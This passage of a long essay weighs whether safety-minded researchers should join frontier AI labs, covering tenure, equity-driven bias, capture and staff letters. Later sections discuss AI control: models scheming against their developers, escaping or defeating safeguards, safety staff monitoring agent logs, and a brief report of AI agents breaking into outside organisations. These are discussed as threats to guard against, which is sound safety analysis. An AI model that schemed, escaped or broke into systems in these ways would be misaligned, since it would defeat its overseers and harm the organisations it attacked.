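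OpenAI and Google show signs of the same process. The anonymous blog post *2027*, by therandomarchivist, reported that OpenAI had rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, and that Google co-founder Sergey Brin had said in October that his company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". Executives have reasons to talk this way whether or not recursive self-improvement is happening quickly.

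But people still direct the work. Much of the speed-up at Anthropic comes from researchers using models as assistants. In the post carried by ETV Bharat, McCandlish noted that, according to METR's findings, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. The part of the period when an hour of safety work is worth many times its usual value may still be ahead.

Several developments would suggest that the critical period had arrived. Research agents might begin to choose and complete important projects without help, and METR said there were some signs of this. Another year of data, including scores for unreleased models, might show the rate of progress still rising. AI might begin to complete much longer tasks in the labs' everyday work, which would answer Naam's objection. The clearest sign would be a lab keeping a finished model from most of its own staff while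 a safety team tested it, because supporters of the crunch-time view expect most of the work to happen in that interval.

Outsiders would learn about most of this months late, so someone who waited for a public report before applying for a job could miss much of the critical period if it is short.

### The chance of still being there

The effect of an uncertain date can be worked out with a simple model, with invented inputs. Suppose the critical period is equally likely to arrive after 1, 2.5, 6 or 20 years, and that an employee leaves at a constant yearly rate h. The probability that she is still there after t years is then

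S(t) = e^(−ht)

If an employee leaves at a rate of 25 per cent a year, which means an average stay of four years, the chance that she is still at the lab is 78 per cent after one year, 54 per cent after two and a half, 22 per cent after six and less than 1 per cent after twenty. The average of the four is about 39 per cent. If there is also a 50 per cent chance that her lab is the one that matters, her chance of being at the right lab at the right time is about 19 per cent.

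That is about as low as the one weak premise in the earlier arithmetic. It is sensitive to both inputs, though.

| Yearly rate of leaving | Arrival after 0.5, 1, 2 or 4 years | Arrival after 1, 2.5, 6 or 20 years | Arrival after 3, 6, 12 or 24 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (average stay of ten years) | 84% | 59% | 42% |
| 25% (average stay of four years) | 66% | 39% | 19% |
| 50% (average stay of two years) | 47% | 24% | 7% |

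These figures still need to be multiplied by the chance of being at the right lab. If the chosen lab has an 80 per cent chance of mattering, the central figure falls from 39 to 31 per cent. If important work happens at several labs at once, the reduction is smaller.

Data on tenure are somewhat encouraging. SignalFire found that 80 per cent of the employees Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, compared with 78 per cent at DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta, as TechRepublic reported. If employees leave at a constant rate h, 80 per cent retention after two years implies h = −ln(0.80)/2, or about 11 per cent a year. The rates for the other three are about 12, 20 and 22 per cent. With the middle set of arrival dates, these rates would give an employee a 57 per cent chance of still being at Anthropic, 54 at DeepMind, 44 at OpenAI and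 41 at Meta.

The Zeki data in Nolan's article allow a rough check. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 research and engineering staff for each one who left, and OpenAI hired 5.7. Their technical headcounts have grown by about 152 and 97 per cent a year since 2022. If a company's headcount grows by a fraction G each year and it makes R hires per departure, its rate of leaving is

h = ln(1 + G) / (R − 1)

which comes to about 4 per cent a year for Anthropic and 14 per cent for OpenAI. These are lower than SignalFire's figures, perhaps because most employees at a company growing this fast are new, and people seldom leave in their first few months. The calculation also combines a growth rate averaged over several years with a hiring ratio from one of them.

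Neither source reports on safety staff separately, and what is known about them is less reassuring. Leike and Sutskever both left OpenAI in May 2024, less than a year into a four-year plan. By that August, Kokotajlo, who had also left, said resignations had decimated the company's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence, according to Fortune (2024). When another group of prominent employees left AI companies in February 2026, Tech Brew (2026) described staff as struggling to balance safety against their employers' need for revenue. The press reports resignations far more often than people staying, so such stories probably exaggerate the rate of departures. But Todd's "couple of years" corresponds to the bottom row of the table, and it applies to the sort of person the argument is about, a pessimist at a company she disagrees with.

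The rate of departures may also not be constant. Disputes over safety are likely to be most frequent when the models become dangerous, so more people could leave or lose their jobs at the start of the critical period. If an employee has a 59 per cent chance of staying until then, and a quarter of the remaining staff leave in the first weeks, her chance of being present for the work falls to 44 per cent.

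In other ways the model is too pessimistic. A person who leaves one frontier lab for another is still at a frontier lab, and people who leave can return, as Weng reportedly did to OpenAI. Employees who would otherwise quit might also stay another year if they think the critical period is close.

### Joining now or later

Todd advises people to plan around the years when they could have the most impact, which may not be the year AGI arrives. For someone working on AI, he expects those years to fall just before and after it. In a slow takeoff, there might still be important things to do ten or fifteen years later. He therefore thinks everyone should plan over at least five to ten years, even if they expect AGI sooner. But with less time, he thinks they should give less weight to building skills and more to doing something useful soon.

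To illustrate the value of preparation, he estimated that if a year of training makes a person 20 per cent more productive, she recovers the lost year in roughly four or five years. The exact figure is five years of work after training, or six years from when she started, because she gains a fifth of a year's work each year. If she had exactly five years left, including the training year, she would do slightly less in total by training (4 × 1.2 = 4.8 years' worth of work), so training would be worthwhile only if it raised her productivity by more than 25 per cent.

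On the crunch-time view, some years matter more than others, which changes the calculation. Suppose the fifth year counts ten times as much as each of the others. Without training, she achieves 4 + 10 = 14 units. If she trains in the first year, she achieves 3 × 1.2 + 10 × 1.2 = 15.6. But if the important year is the first, she spends it training and achieves only 4.8 units instead of 14. If there is a one-in-five chance that the important year comes first, and it otherwise comes fifth, training is slightly worse on average.

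The same trade-off applies to joining a lab. Someone who joins early has time to learn its systems and earn the trust of the people who decide on access, and she is already inside if the company stops hiring. The leading companies are now expanding their technical staff rapidly, but a lab whose AI systems can do most of the research will need fewer new people, and a lab worried about leaks may not want to bring in strangers. By the time the period has obviously begun, it may be very hard to get hired.

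Someone who waits can see which company is ahead before choosing one. In the meantime she can criticise all of them in public, or change her mind and campaign for a pause, and she does nothing to speed up AI development. She also doesn't use up her tolerance for working at a company she distrusts. If she can stand about two years of it and the critical period is four years away, joining today would probably mean leaving before it started.

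A rough rule follows from the tenure model. Let q be the chance that she could get a useful position in time if she waited until the period was close. Joining now gives her a better chance of being there only if the period arrives within

t = −ln(q) / h

years. If q is 40 per cent and she would leave at a rate of 25 per cent a year, the answer is about 3.7 years. At Todd's "couple of years", or 50 per cent a year, it falls to 1.8. At 10 per cent it rises to about nine. Any harm her work does in the meantime shortens all of these times, while anything she learns at the lab and couldn't learn elsewhere lengthens them.

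So the pessimist who would be most unhappy at a lab has the strongest reason to wait, unless she accepts the forecasts for 2027. If she does, waiting gains her very little, and she should apply now or find another way to contribute. If she expects the critical period in the 2030s, a job she takes today is unlikely to put her at a lab during it, so she would need a different reason to take the job.

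Few people can be confident enough in either date to act on it alone. A reasonable compromise is to take a position that would be worth having even if the period came much later, and to set a date for reconsidering it, as Carlini did when he committed to one year. The position could be at a lab or at an organisation that works closely with several labs. By Todd's account, METR had about twenty projects it considered really useful in spring 2026 and enough staff for two or three. An engineer who joined METR would gain experience with the labs' systems and get to know people at more than one company, without having to guess which company will be ahead.

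## How a lab can change its staff before the period comes

The tenure estimates count a researcher as present if she still has her job when the critical period begins. But by then she could have lost her reason for taking it. After four years at a lab, she might no longer think its models are very dangerous, or she might still think so but have stopped saying it in meetings. If her pay, her colleagues or the lab's rules caused the change, the fifth premise of the argument fails even though she is at the right lab at the right time.

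Shares, colleagues and restrictions on speech can each change a person who works at a lab. Promotions and resignations also change who works there, and therefore who the remaining staff work with.

### Shares and the cost of leaving

An employee who leaves early can give up shares worth a great deal. Suppose a researcher joins with a grant worth $2 million that vests, or becomes hers, evenly over four years. If she leaves after one year, she gives up $1.5 million, or $4.5 million if the share price has tripled by then. The cost of leaving therefore rises as the company succeeds, and may be highest just when the models become dangerous. According to 80,000 Hours, some people at the labs stay longer than they think they should because of the money.

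An employee keeps her vested shares wherever she works, so they don't tie her to the job, but they do give her a stake in the company's success. If her test results could delay a product by three months, she has a financial reason to find them unconvincing.

OpenAI was worth about $86 billion in November 2023. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the company was seeking to raise money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. At that valuation, a holding worth $1 million in March would be worth about $1.6 million if the number of shares had stayed the same. The true gain would be somewhat smaller because the company issues new shares when it raises money.

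An employee who wants to reduce her stake may have to wait, because staff of a private company can generally sell shares only when the company arranges it. In October 2025, OpenAI arranged a sale in which current and former staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares. Late that year, an Anthropic employee who had pledged half of his shares to charity wrote that he had not yet had a chance to sell any. A stock-market listing would make selling much easier, but newly listed companies usually bar staff from selling for about the first six months, which could last through all of a short critical period.

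### The views of colleagues

Some people 80,000 Hours consulted advised against working at a frontier lab because colleagues might change an employee's mind for reasons she wouldn't endorse. 80,000 Hours thinks a complete reversal is unlikely, since the leading companies are at least somewhat concerned about the risks. It is more worried that someone who rightly thinks her employer underrates the danger might gradually come to underrate it too.

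A lab could change a new employee's views without anyone trying to persuade her. In her first month, she asks why the lab trusts a certain safety test, and a capable, friendly colleague gives her a fairly good answer. She still has doubts, but everyone else seems satisfied, and if she keeps asking, she will be the person who always asks about it. Meanwhile, she hears the case for the lab's plans every day at work and the case against them only when she sees old friends. After two years, she can recall many more arguments for the plans than against them, and that may be enough to change her view.

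### Restrictions on speech

Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it. According to 80,000 Hours, those who signed also could not acknowledge that the agreements existed. OpenAI stopped the practice after a public outcry. Kokotajlo had refused to sign when he left that April and, by his own account, expected to lose shares that made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

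The agreements applied to departing employees, but they also limited what everyone else could learn. An applicant who asked former employees about OpenAI's faults might have heard of none, without knowing that they had given up the right to discuss them. Current staff who wondered why a colleague had resigned had the same problem.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained publicly in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024) that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns to anyone except the companies responsible, as The Hill reported. Six of the eight former employees felt free to sign by name. Of the five current employees, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind did. The other four were at OpenAI.

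Restricting what an employee can say may make her less willing to object, which may in turn change what she believes. Suppose she explains her company's safety plans to officials six times a year and has to leave out her own doubts. Psychologists have long found that people tend to change their private opinions to match positions they have taken in public, because otherwise they would have to see themselves as hypocrites.

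### Promotions and resignations

A lab's leadership can become less worried than its staff without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 300 of a lab's 1,000 employees often object to its plans. In each round of promotion, managers promote 20 per cent of the agreeable staff and 10 per cent of the objectors. After two rounds, 28 agreeable people and 3 objectors have reached the top, so objectors make up about 10 per cent of the leadership, compared with 30 per cent of the original staff. The managers may not intend this. They might prefer people who finish projects on time, and objectors tend to delay projects.

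Resignations have a similar effect. If 30 of 100 employees are pessimists and 30 per cent of them leave each year, compared with 10 per cent of the others, then after three years about 10 pessimists and 51 others remain. Not counting new recruits, the pessimists' share has fallen from 30 to 17 per cent. The remaining pessimists have fewer allies and hear fewer doubts from colleagues, which makes it easier to change their minds and also gives them another reason to leave.

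Both sets of figures are invented, and there is little public evidence on whom the labs promote. The departures of safety staff from OpenAI in 2024 fit the pattern. But a company can also promote people because they are worried. Many senior people at the leading labs publicly support preparing to slow AI development, so being worried has not prevented a successful career in at least some labs.

### Capture and learning

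A researcher who becomes less worried at a lab may have learned something, perhaps that a monitoring method works better than outsiders think. Carlsmith said when he joined Anthropic that he didn't want to rule out learning things that would bring his views closer to those of its staff. That is reasonable, since a person who treated every reassuring result as a sign of capture could never discover that she had been too worried.

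If the monitoring results would have persuaded her wherever she worked, she has learned from them. If she would have found them weak while working at a university, the job has probably affected her judgement. She has no easy way to check, because she can't also live through the same two years at the university. In both cases she remembers reading the results and finding them convincing. Her job could have affected which results she saw, how hard she looked for mistakes and when she stopped looking, without her noticing.

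Capture should be easier to detect in a group. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 40 per cent before she joins a lab, and thinks that what she sees there is equally likely to lower her estimate to 20 per cent or raise it to 60. Those average to 40, as they should, because if she expected the evidence to lower her estimate on average, she would already have a reason to lower it. So if a hundred such pessimists joined labs and ninety became less worried, something other than evidence might be influencing them.

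Even this test could mislead. One piece of good news about alignment might reach all hundred people and give most of them good reason to worry less. And if those who become more worried resign, a survey of the remaining staff will mostly cover people who became less worried, even if the lab captured nobody.

### What experiments found about bargaining

The best evidence that people can't see such effects in themselves comes from other fields. In an experiment reported in *Creating Convergence* (1997), Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff gave 98 business students 27 pages about a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Half played the injured plaintiff, who was suing for $100,000, and half played the defendant. Each pair had thirty minutes to settle, and each side paid $5,000 in pretend legal fees for every five minutes without an agreement. If they failed to agree, the plaintiff received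 $30,560, the amount a real judge had awarded after reading the same pages.

Before bargaining, the students guessed the judge's award and could earn a reward for a close guess. Although both sides had read the same material, the plaintiffs' guesses were on average about $21,800 higher than the defendants'. About 35 per cent of these pairs failed to settle. The experimenters had assigned the sides at random, so a student's side should not have affected the guess.

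Another group of students first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. Their average gap between guesses fell to about $4,700, and only 4 per cent of pairs failed to settle. In the team's earlier work, a warning alone had achieved nothing. Students who learned about the bias expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think they were immune. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) traces the bias to the selective way people evaluate information, which would explain why listing weaknesses helps when a warning doesn't.

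### What experiments found about auditors

Auditors are a closer comparison, because the companies that pay them also want them to approve the accounts. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors five accounting cases that the rules didn't clearly settle. Some auditors read that the company had hired them, and others that they worked for an outside investor. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for the others. The auditors had no real client and weren't paid more for approving.

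Their next experiment put members of the public in groups of four. One person was selling a fictional company, another was buying it, and each had an agent. The agents first advised their clients in public. Then each agent privately estimated the company's true value. They were told to be impartial and offered a $3 bonus for coming within $3 million of the value that independent experts had chosen. The experts' value was $14 million, while the sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents $9.8 million.

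The agents had some idea that their role had influenced them but badly underestimated how much. On average, the buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by $130,000, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the experts'. In a third experiment, 57 per cent of the agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, but only 25 per cent were.

Some agents received a flat $9, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some depended on the client's generosity afterwards. Their private estimates were not significantly more biased under one scheme than another, but that comparison had only about nine agents for each combination of role and pay, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. In the third experiment every agent received the flat fee, and the bias was still there, including among agents who never met their clients.

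### From the laboratory to the lab

These results suggest that a safety researcher at a frontier lab could become biased just by working for one side, even if she had no financial stake in the lab. She would probably also underestimate the effect. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" in explaining why professionals often don't realise how much conflicts of interest have compromised them.

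The size of the effect at a lab is harder to predict. The participants played a role for perhaps an hour and had a few dollars at stake, whereas lab staff may work for one company for years and own millions of dollars of its shares, so their bias could be much larger. It could also be smaller, because the agents' job was to argue for their client, while a safety researcher's job may be to find faults in her employer's models. Her colleagues can also check her work, and later tests may expose faults she misses.

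The auditors also kept some independence. Those who imagined working for the company still rejected its accounts about 71 per cent of the time, though they may have been unusually careful, because they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after a scandal, and had signed a form that mentioned auditor bias. In a hundred borderline cases, they would approve about eight more than the other group. A safety team with the same bias would still stop many bad plans, but it might approve one with serious consequences.

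Both sets of experiments used cases that reasonable people could decide either way, and whether to trust a new model will probably be such a case. Even a captured employee can see that something is wrong if a model repeatedly breaks out of its test environment. Her employer's interest can influence her more easily when ten tests look good and one is ambiguous.

### The staff letter of November 2023

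On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it but giving few details. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board reinstated him and resigned. The board gave in. People who worry about capture often cite this letter because the staff sided against a board whose legal duty was to humanity, not investors.

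Money is one explanation, since employees were about to sell shares at the $86 billion valuation and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. But they also had other reasons to sign. Many admired Altman, the board had not explained itself, and the company they had built looked likely to collapse. Once most of their colleagues had signed, the few who hadn't stood out. Sutskever, who had voted as a board member to dismiss Altman, signed too and said he regretted his part in it.

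All these explanations predict that many employees would sign the letter, so the number of signatures can't show which one is right. If money was the main cause, employees with large holdings should have signed more readily than recent recruits with few shares, but the size of a holding should have mattered less if the cause was loyalty or anger at the board. An employee who agreed with the board would have been lonely that week, when about nine in ten of her colleagues had publicly taken the other side.

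### Whether an employee can know

In the comments under Carlsmith's 2025 post, a reader argued that anyone with influence over risk assessment should make sure they wouldn't lose a fortune if their own findings were bad news. An Anthropic employee who held shares replied that they hardly affected his decisions, and that he didn't notice himself thinking about the shares' value when he argued inside the company for measures that would cost it money.

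Another commenter objected that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, so not thinking about the money proves little. The employee accepted that outsiders had no reason to take his word for it. He didn't claim to be unbiased, but thought that his social circle, his secure and prestigious job, the appeal of being in the know and a dislike of hurting people influenced him far more than his shares did.

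The experiments give his ranking some support, because working for one side biased people however they were paid. But the buyers' agents misjudged the size of their own bias by a factor of about thirty. The employee would probably give the same sincere answer even if the shares had affected him. His denial is therefore very weak evidence, and so is a critic's confidence that the money must have changed him.

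Carlsmith took the concern seriously but decided to accept the shares for the time being. His reasons included what he could donate, as well as security, freedom in his later career and helping his family. He said he might give the shares up later if his role or the situation changed. By then he would have spent some time at the company and would have more money at stake.

### The letter of July 2026

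If capture were severe, lab employees would rarely express alarm in public, but many did in July 2026. According to Fortune (2026), more than 1,200 signed "Pacing the Frontier", including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development, but they didn't yet ask for a slowdown.

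Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces Andrew Trask's count of the share of each lab's staff who signed the letter, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. By his count, 9.8 per cent signed at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind. Anthropic's higher share doesn't show that it does the least to bring its staff's views into line with its own, because worried people have long preferred to work there and its chief executive had signed.

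Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). So an employee who signed was agreeing with her employer on a proposal that didn't require the company to change anything immediately. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 signatories are anonymous in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list published by the GitHub user akrolsmir. Some may have wanted to avoid abuse online, but others may have doubted that their managers would approve. The proportion is still much lower than among the current employees who signed in 2024.

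Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, thought the signatories were understating the danger. He complained that phrases such as "emerging risks" could mean anything from present faults to the end of humanity. Mowshowitz replied that the ambiguity was deliberate and made so many signatures possible. If so, readers can't tell from the letter how worried most of its signatories are.

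Some of the comments left with the signatures are better evidence. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in a deadly race and had to coordinate a slowdown to survive. His colleague Micah Carroll thought that an indefinite ban on AI development might soon be necessary. Neither company had asked for that. These employees at least were still willing to disagree, though those who no longer were probably wouldn't have commented.

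Staff have also opposed plans that their employers were still considering. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes a petition for limits on military AI, which employees signed while both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept an arrangement that Anthropic had rejected. Signing it was probably riskier than signing a letter the company had helped to write. But an employee who objects to military uses of AI might still trust her company's safety tests.

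Resignations are stronger evidence about the individual. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed the July letter, left in September before his shares had vested and warned that AI could kill all humans, as NDTV reported. He evidently hadn't let the money sway him. But his departure also left Anthropic with one fewer dissenter, making the remaining staff slightly more uniform in their views.

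### The chance of being present and unchanged

The tenure model can include capture as another way of being lost to the purpose. Suppose that an employee leaves at a rate h of 25 per cent a year, as before, and that capture happens at a constant rate c of 10 per cent a year. The probability that after t years she is still at the lab and still has her original aims is

U(t) = e^(−(h + c)t)

With the same four equally likely arrival dates, after 1, 2.5, 6 or 20 years, the average falls from 39 per cent to about 31. If there is also a 50 per cent chance that her lab is the one that matters, the average falls from about 19 per cent to 16. The 10 per cent figure for capture is a guess, since nobody has measured how often it happens.

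| Yearly rate of leaving | No capture | Capture at 5% a year | Capture at 10% a year | Capture at 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 50% | 44% | 35% |
| 25% | 39% | 35% | 31% | 26% |
| 50% | 24% | 22% | 20% | 17% |

The longer people stay at a lab, the more likely they are to be captured. If capture changed people at a rate of 10 per cent a year, it would have changed about 10 per cent of those still at the lab after one year and about 45 per cent after six. Good retention is therefore less reassuring than it looked, since some people may stay because they no longer object.

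In the model, capture is complete and permanent, but in practice an employee might lose a little of her judgement, or regain it after a bad incident. A captured employee is also counted as absent, but she could do more harm than an absent one. If outsiders know her as a pessimist, they may find her approval of a new AI system especially convincing.

### Safeguards

Employees can take the obvious precaution of writing down, before they start, what would be reason enough to leave. It is hard to choose conditions that are both important and clear. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, said in an interview, speaking only for himself, that if he ran an AI company, no particular level of capability would make him stop development. He would stop if a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If he were merely unsure about the model, his decision would depend on what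 a pause could achieve politically. An employee with a similar rule would have to interpret it when the job had the most influence over her.

She could make the conditions easier to judge by basing them on events that other people can see. For example, she might agree with two friends to leave if the lab published a weaker safety policy without a reason they found convincing, or if she lost access to its best model. The friends would decide whether a condition had been met. Every six months, she could also write out the best case against staying. This exercise worked well for students in the bargaining experiment, but they used it for a single negotiation, and nobody knows whether it would keep working when repeated.

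Savings make it possible to act on such a decision. Suppose an employee takes home $320,000 a year in cash. If she spends $100,000 a year, after two years she will have saved enough to live for more than four years without a salary, but if she spends $280,000, her savings will last only a little over three months. Carlsmith planned to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave and see the shares lose their value. This removes one reason to stay but does little to reduce the influence of colleagues.

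Pledging shares to charity is a weaker safeguard than it seems. According to the discussion under Carlsmith's post, Anthropic adds three dollars to every dollar that early employees donate, on up to half of their shares. If such an employee pledged $2 million of her $4 million in shares, charities would receive $8 million. If the share price then halved and the company's contribution fell with it, she would lose $1 million instead of $2 million, but the charities would lose $4 million. An employee who cares a great deal about those charities might therefore have a stronger reason to protect the company than before she pledged.

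Refusing shares removes an employee's equity stake entirely, and outsiders can see that she has none. This seems most worthwhile for someone who judges whether models are safe. But her salary still gives her something to lose, and the flat fee didn't protect the agents in the experiments. One commenter also thought colleagues might listen more to someone who could say that a delay would cost her money too. If only safety staff had to give up shares, their jobs would pay less than jobs making models more powerful, and some good candidates would take those jobs instead.

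Disclosing a researcher's shares does not remove the conflict of interest. Ethical Systems' *Conflicts of Interest* reports that disclosure is often ineffective and can make matters worse, for instance by making advisers feel freer to give biased advice. Even when a board knows about a researcher's shares, it can't tell how much to discount her advice.

If she often sees friends outside the lab who are willing to disagree with her, they can help counter her colleagues' influence. They may have the opposite bias, since a circle of committed pessimists also rewards agreement. The larger problem is that they can't assess confidential evidence she isn't allowed to show them. METR's team at Anthropic has less of this problem because its members can see much of what the staff see. They also work for someone else, rather like the auditors who imagined reporting to an investor. If the team were regularly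 more worried than the staff about the same models, she would have some reason to doubt her own judgement.

Carlsmith also agreed on terms for his public writing before he joined. He needs Anthropic's approval to write about his own work there, but he can write freely about other AI topics if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He expected informal pressure and lack of time to limit his writing too, and said that if the arrangement failed, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave. An employee's friends can easily check part of this, even if they know nothing about her work. If she used to publish criticism of the labs every month and has published none for a year, they can ask her why.

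Most of these precautions make it easier to leave, which in the tenure model lowers her chance of still being at the lab. Suppose savings and written conditions halve the rate of capture from 10 to 5 per cent a year but raise the rate of leaving from 25 to 30. The two rates still total 35 per cent, so her chance of being at the lab with her aims intact is still 31 per cent. But she is less likely to be there in the critical period as someone who has stopped objecting and whose reputation reassures others.

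## What a few inside staff could change

A researcher who still has her job and her aims when the critical period begins will be one of perhaps several thousand employees, most of whom are trying to make the models more capable. The sixth premise is that she and a few like-minded colleagues could get the lab to take precautions it would otherwise skip. Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI, which in 2023 promised a large share of its computing power to alignment, and from the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into outside organisations and two labs stopped some of their training.

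### Ten people at a careless company

Shlegeris set his scenario at a company that is in a hurry, bad at implementing safety measures and unwilling to make much effort. Its leaders occasionally mention AI risk but don't take seriously the possibility of a model scheming against them, though about ten employees do. A very cautious company might aim to keep the chance of its AI systems escaping in their first year of use below 1 per cent, and below 5 per cent even if a model tries fairly hard to defeat the safeguards. He worried that people planning for AI safety too often assume a responsible company with a long lead, when the leading company could easily be careless. If many companies were using powerful AI at once, he thought some of them would very likely be this careless.

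The ten would have the same options as the staff of a responsible company. They could gather evidence of danger, hoping to persuade the company to do more. They could add safeguards that make an AI system less likely to escape or cause some other disaster. Or they could do alignment research to produce a model that people could reasonably trust with the rest of the work.

In the scenario, as at many start-ups, employees who want to do something can usually just do it. But the ten have little political capital. They can continue only while leaving them alone is easier for the company than firing them, so their work must use few resources and cause their colleagues almost no trouble. Shlegeris expects the company to remove any safeguard that makes other people's work harder.

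Suppose a safety check delays each of 500 engineers by twenty minutes a day. The company loses about 167 hours of work daily, which is the full-time work of 21 people, or twice the size of the safety team. A manager with a deadline could switch the check off without being hostile to safety.

The ten can still use complicated methods if nobody else has to deal with the complexity. For example, they could use elaborate software of their own to analyse records of what the company's AI agents did the day before. The engineers wouldn't notice if that software failed, whereas a failure would stop everyone's work if the ten had to approve each action before an agent took it.

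Shlegeris thinks ten people could substantially reduce the risk from such a company if they were really thoughtful, though he doesn't estimate by how much. This is plausible mainly because the first precautions there would be the easiest. He would like every major developer to have at least some staff who work hard on misalignment with a minimal budget.

### How much the ten could get

The discussion under the post was less optimistic. Shlegeris sometimes imagined the ten having 3 per cent of the company's computing power. A commenter who had argued for that figure (probably Greenblatt, whom the post credits with helping to develop many of its ideas) reasoned that if the company has about 1,000 researchers, ten people are 1 per cent of them and might expect 1 per cent of the computing power. They could get more, the commenter argued, because some of their requests would seem reasonable to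 anyone, such as monitoring how staff use the models, or training a model to give good forecasts and advice.

Rohin Shah, a research scientist on Google DeepMind's technical AGI safety team, also started from 1 per cent but lowered it because safety research usually needs less computing than training new models does. The company would also presumably find the team's work less useful than its other research, or its other researchers would already be doing it. He estimated 0.3 per cent for ten typical safety researchers and perhaps 1 per cent for an unusually well-chosen group. He thought the difference mattered little, because a team could do useful safety work with 0.3 per cent.

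Shah's main objection was that there are "approximately zero useful things" that make no one's work harder, because real production systems are under so many constraints. Another commenter agreed, saying that engineers move on as soon as something barely works, so anyone who wants to change it later has to offer a benefit that outweighs the risk of breaking it.

The reply to Shah was that he was relying too much on his experience of Google, whose systems are more complicated than most, and that the ten would mostly be dealing with AI systems used inside the company. Shah had already allowed one exception, saying he could imagine the team examining records of internal AI use after the fact. This would make some people's work harder, but probably not by much, and the team could make it more acceptable by including analyses the company wanted anyway. Someone else suggested safeguards that also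 improve the product, such as by catching attempts to misuse it.

This exception covers much of what the ten would most want to do, so the two sides are closer than Shah's "approximately zero" makes them sound. But a team that only reads records afterwards can't prevent the first serious incident. It can find out quickly that something has gone wrong, but it still needs someone with authority to act on what it finds.

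Much also depends on who the ten are. A commenter others called Zac thought Shlegeris "far overestimates the influence and resources" of such staff. Shah agreed that ten safety researchers picked at random probably wouldn't accomplish much, and the defender of the 3 per cent figure accepted that some of the ten would need persistence and political skill unusual among people who work on AI safety. The sixth premise is therefore harder to satisfy than it would be if any ten would do. If one safety researcher in five has these traits, a random group of ten has an 11 per cent chance of including no one with them and a 38 per cent chance of including at most one.

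Managers might also stop hiring people who worry about misalignment if they concluded that such employees always cause problems. And a company that doesn't want evidence of danger may prevent its staff from looking for it or publishing it.

A former OpenAI employee wrote that many of the policies safety staff had pushed for, including some of his own, were mostly for show, because they signalled that a company cared but did little to make anyone safer. He really wished OpenAI would take a few other measures, most clearly better security. He had left partly because he didn't trust the leadership, not because of those policies. So inside staff might win several arguments with management and still reduce the risk very little.

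### Where one more person counts

Shlegeris has spoken to many people who left leading AI companies because they thought their employers were not careful enough. He said most of them found working there very unpleasant and expected to do better research elsewhere. He usually advises such people to stay if the company has very few safety staff, although his advice depends on their skills.

He does not extend this advice to Anthropic, which already has many people who share the aim. The square-root assumption from the earlier comparison of labs gives a rough idea of the difference. If a careless lab has ten such employees and Anthropic has 200 (an invented figure), an eleventh person at the careless lab adds more than four times as much as a 201st at Anthropic. A pessimist who joins Anthropic because she likes the company would therefore need another reason to think she will make a difference,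 such as a rare skill or research that other companies can use.

Commenters disagreed about whether the people who left had achieved anything by leaving. Zac thought only one or two had resigned in protest at poor safety policies. Another commenter counted about six who had publicly criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left. An outgoing employee can say things in public that the remaining staff can't, but only once, and the lab then has one fewer person to install the safeguards.

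### Whether a lab would give its AI workers to alignment

In the ten-person scenario, the company only has to tolerate safeguards. The plan for automated alignment research requires far more from the lab, because someone has to commit a large part of its AI labour to alignment instead of building the next model.

Critics of the plan point out that most of the labs' human researchers work on making models more capable. This raises the question of why a lab that would assign most of its human-level AI systems to alignment research doesn't already assign most of its human researchers to it. The labs say that they have to keep up with competitors. When the first lab has human-level systems, the next may be only a few months behind, so the same reason will still apply, and it could continue to apply until the systems are too dangerous to control.

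A lab could answer that present models are not dangerous enough to justify such a large change, and that it will make the change when they are. This position is consistent, but outsiders would have to trust the lab to give up the most when the potential gains are largest. Critics would find that easier to believe if labs were already giving up something substantial.

A better answer doesn't require the labs to change their priorities. Suppose 50 of a lab's 1,000 researchers work on alignment and the other 950 on capabilities, and AI systems then multiply everyone's output by twenty. The alignment group would do the work of 1,000 people without any increase in its share. The capabilities group would do the work of 19,000, so the ratio would stay at 19 to 1. If shortages of computing power slow capabilities research more than alignment research, the ratio might even shift towards alignment.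 Whether 5 per cent is enough depends on how quickly the problem gets harder as models improve, and nobody knows that. But a larger share would presumably help, and inside staff might be able to win one.

AI systems should also be easier to reassign than people. A physicist who loves training large models may resign if her manager moves her to safety research, whereas a manager can give a thousand agents a new task in an afternoon. But the computing power to run the agents still has to come from someone's budget, and OpenAI's safety staff have already argued with the company about computing budgets.

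### OpenAI's 20 per cent

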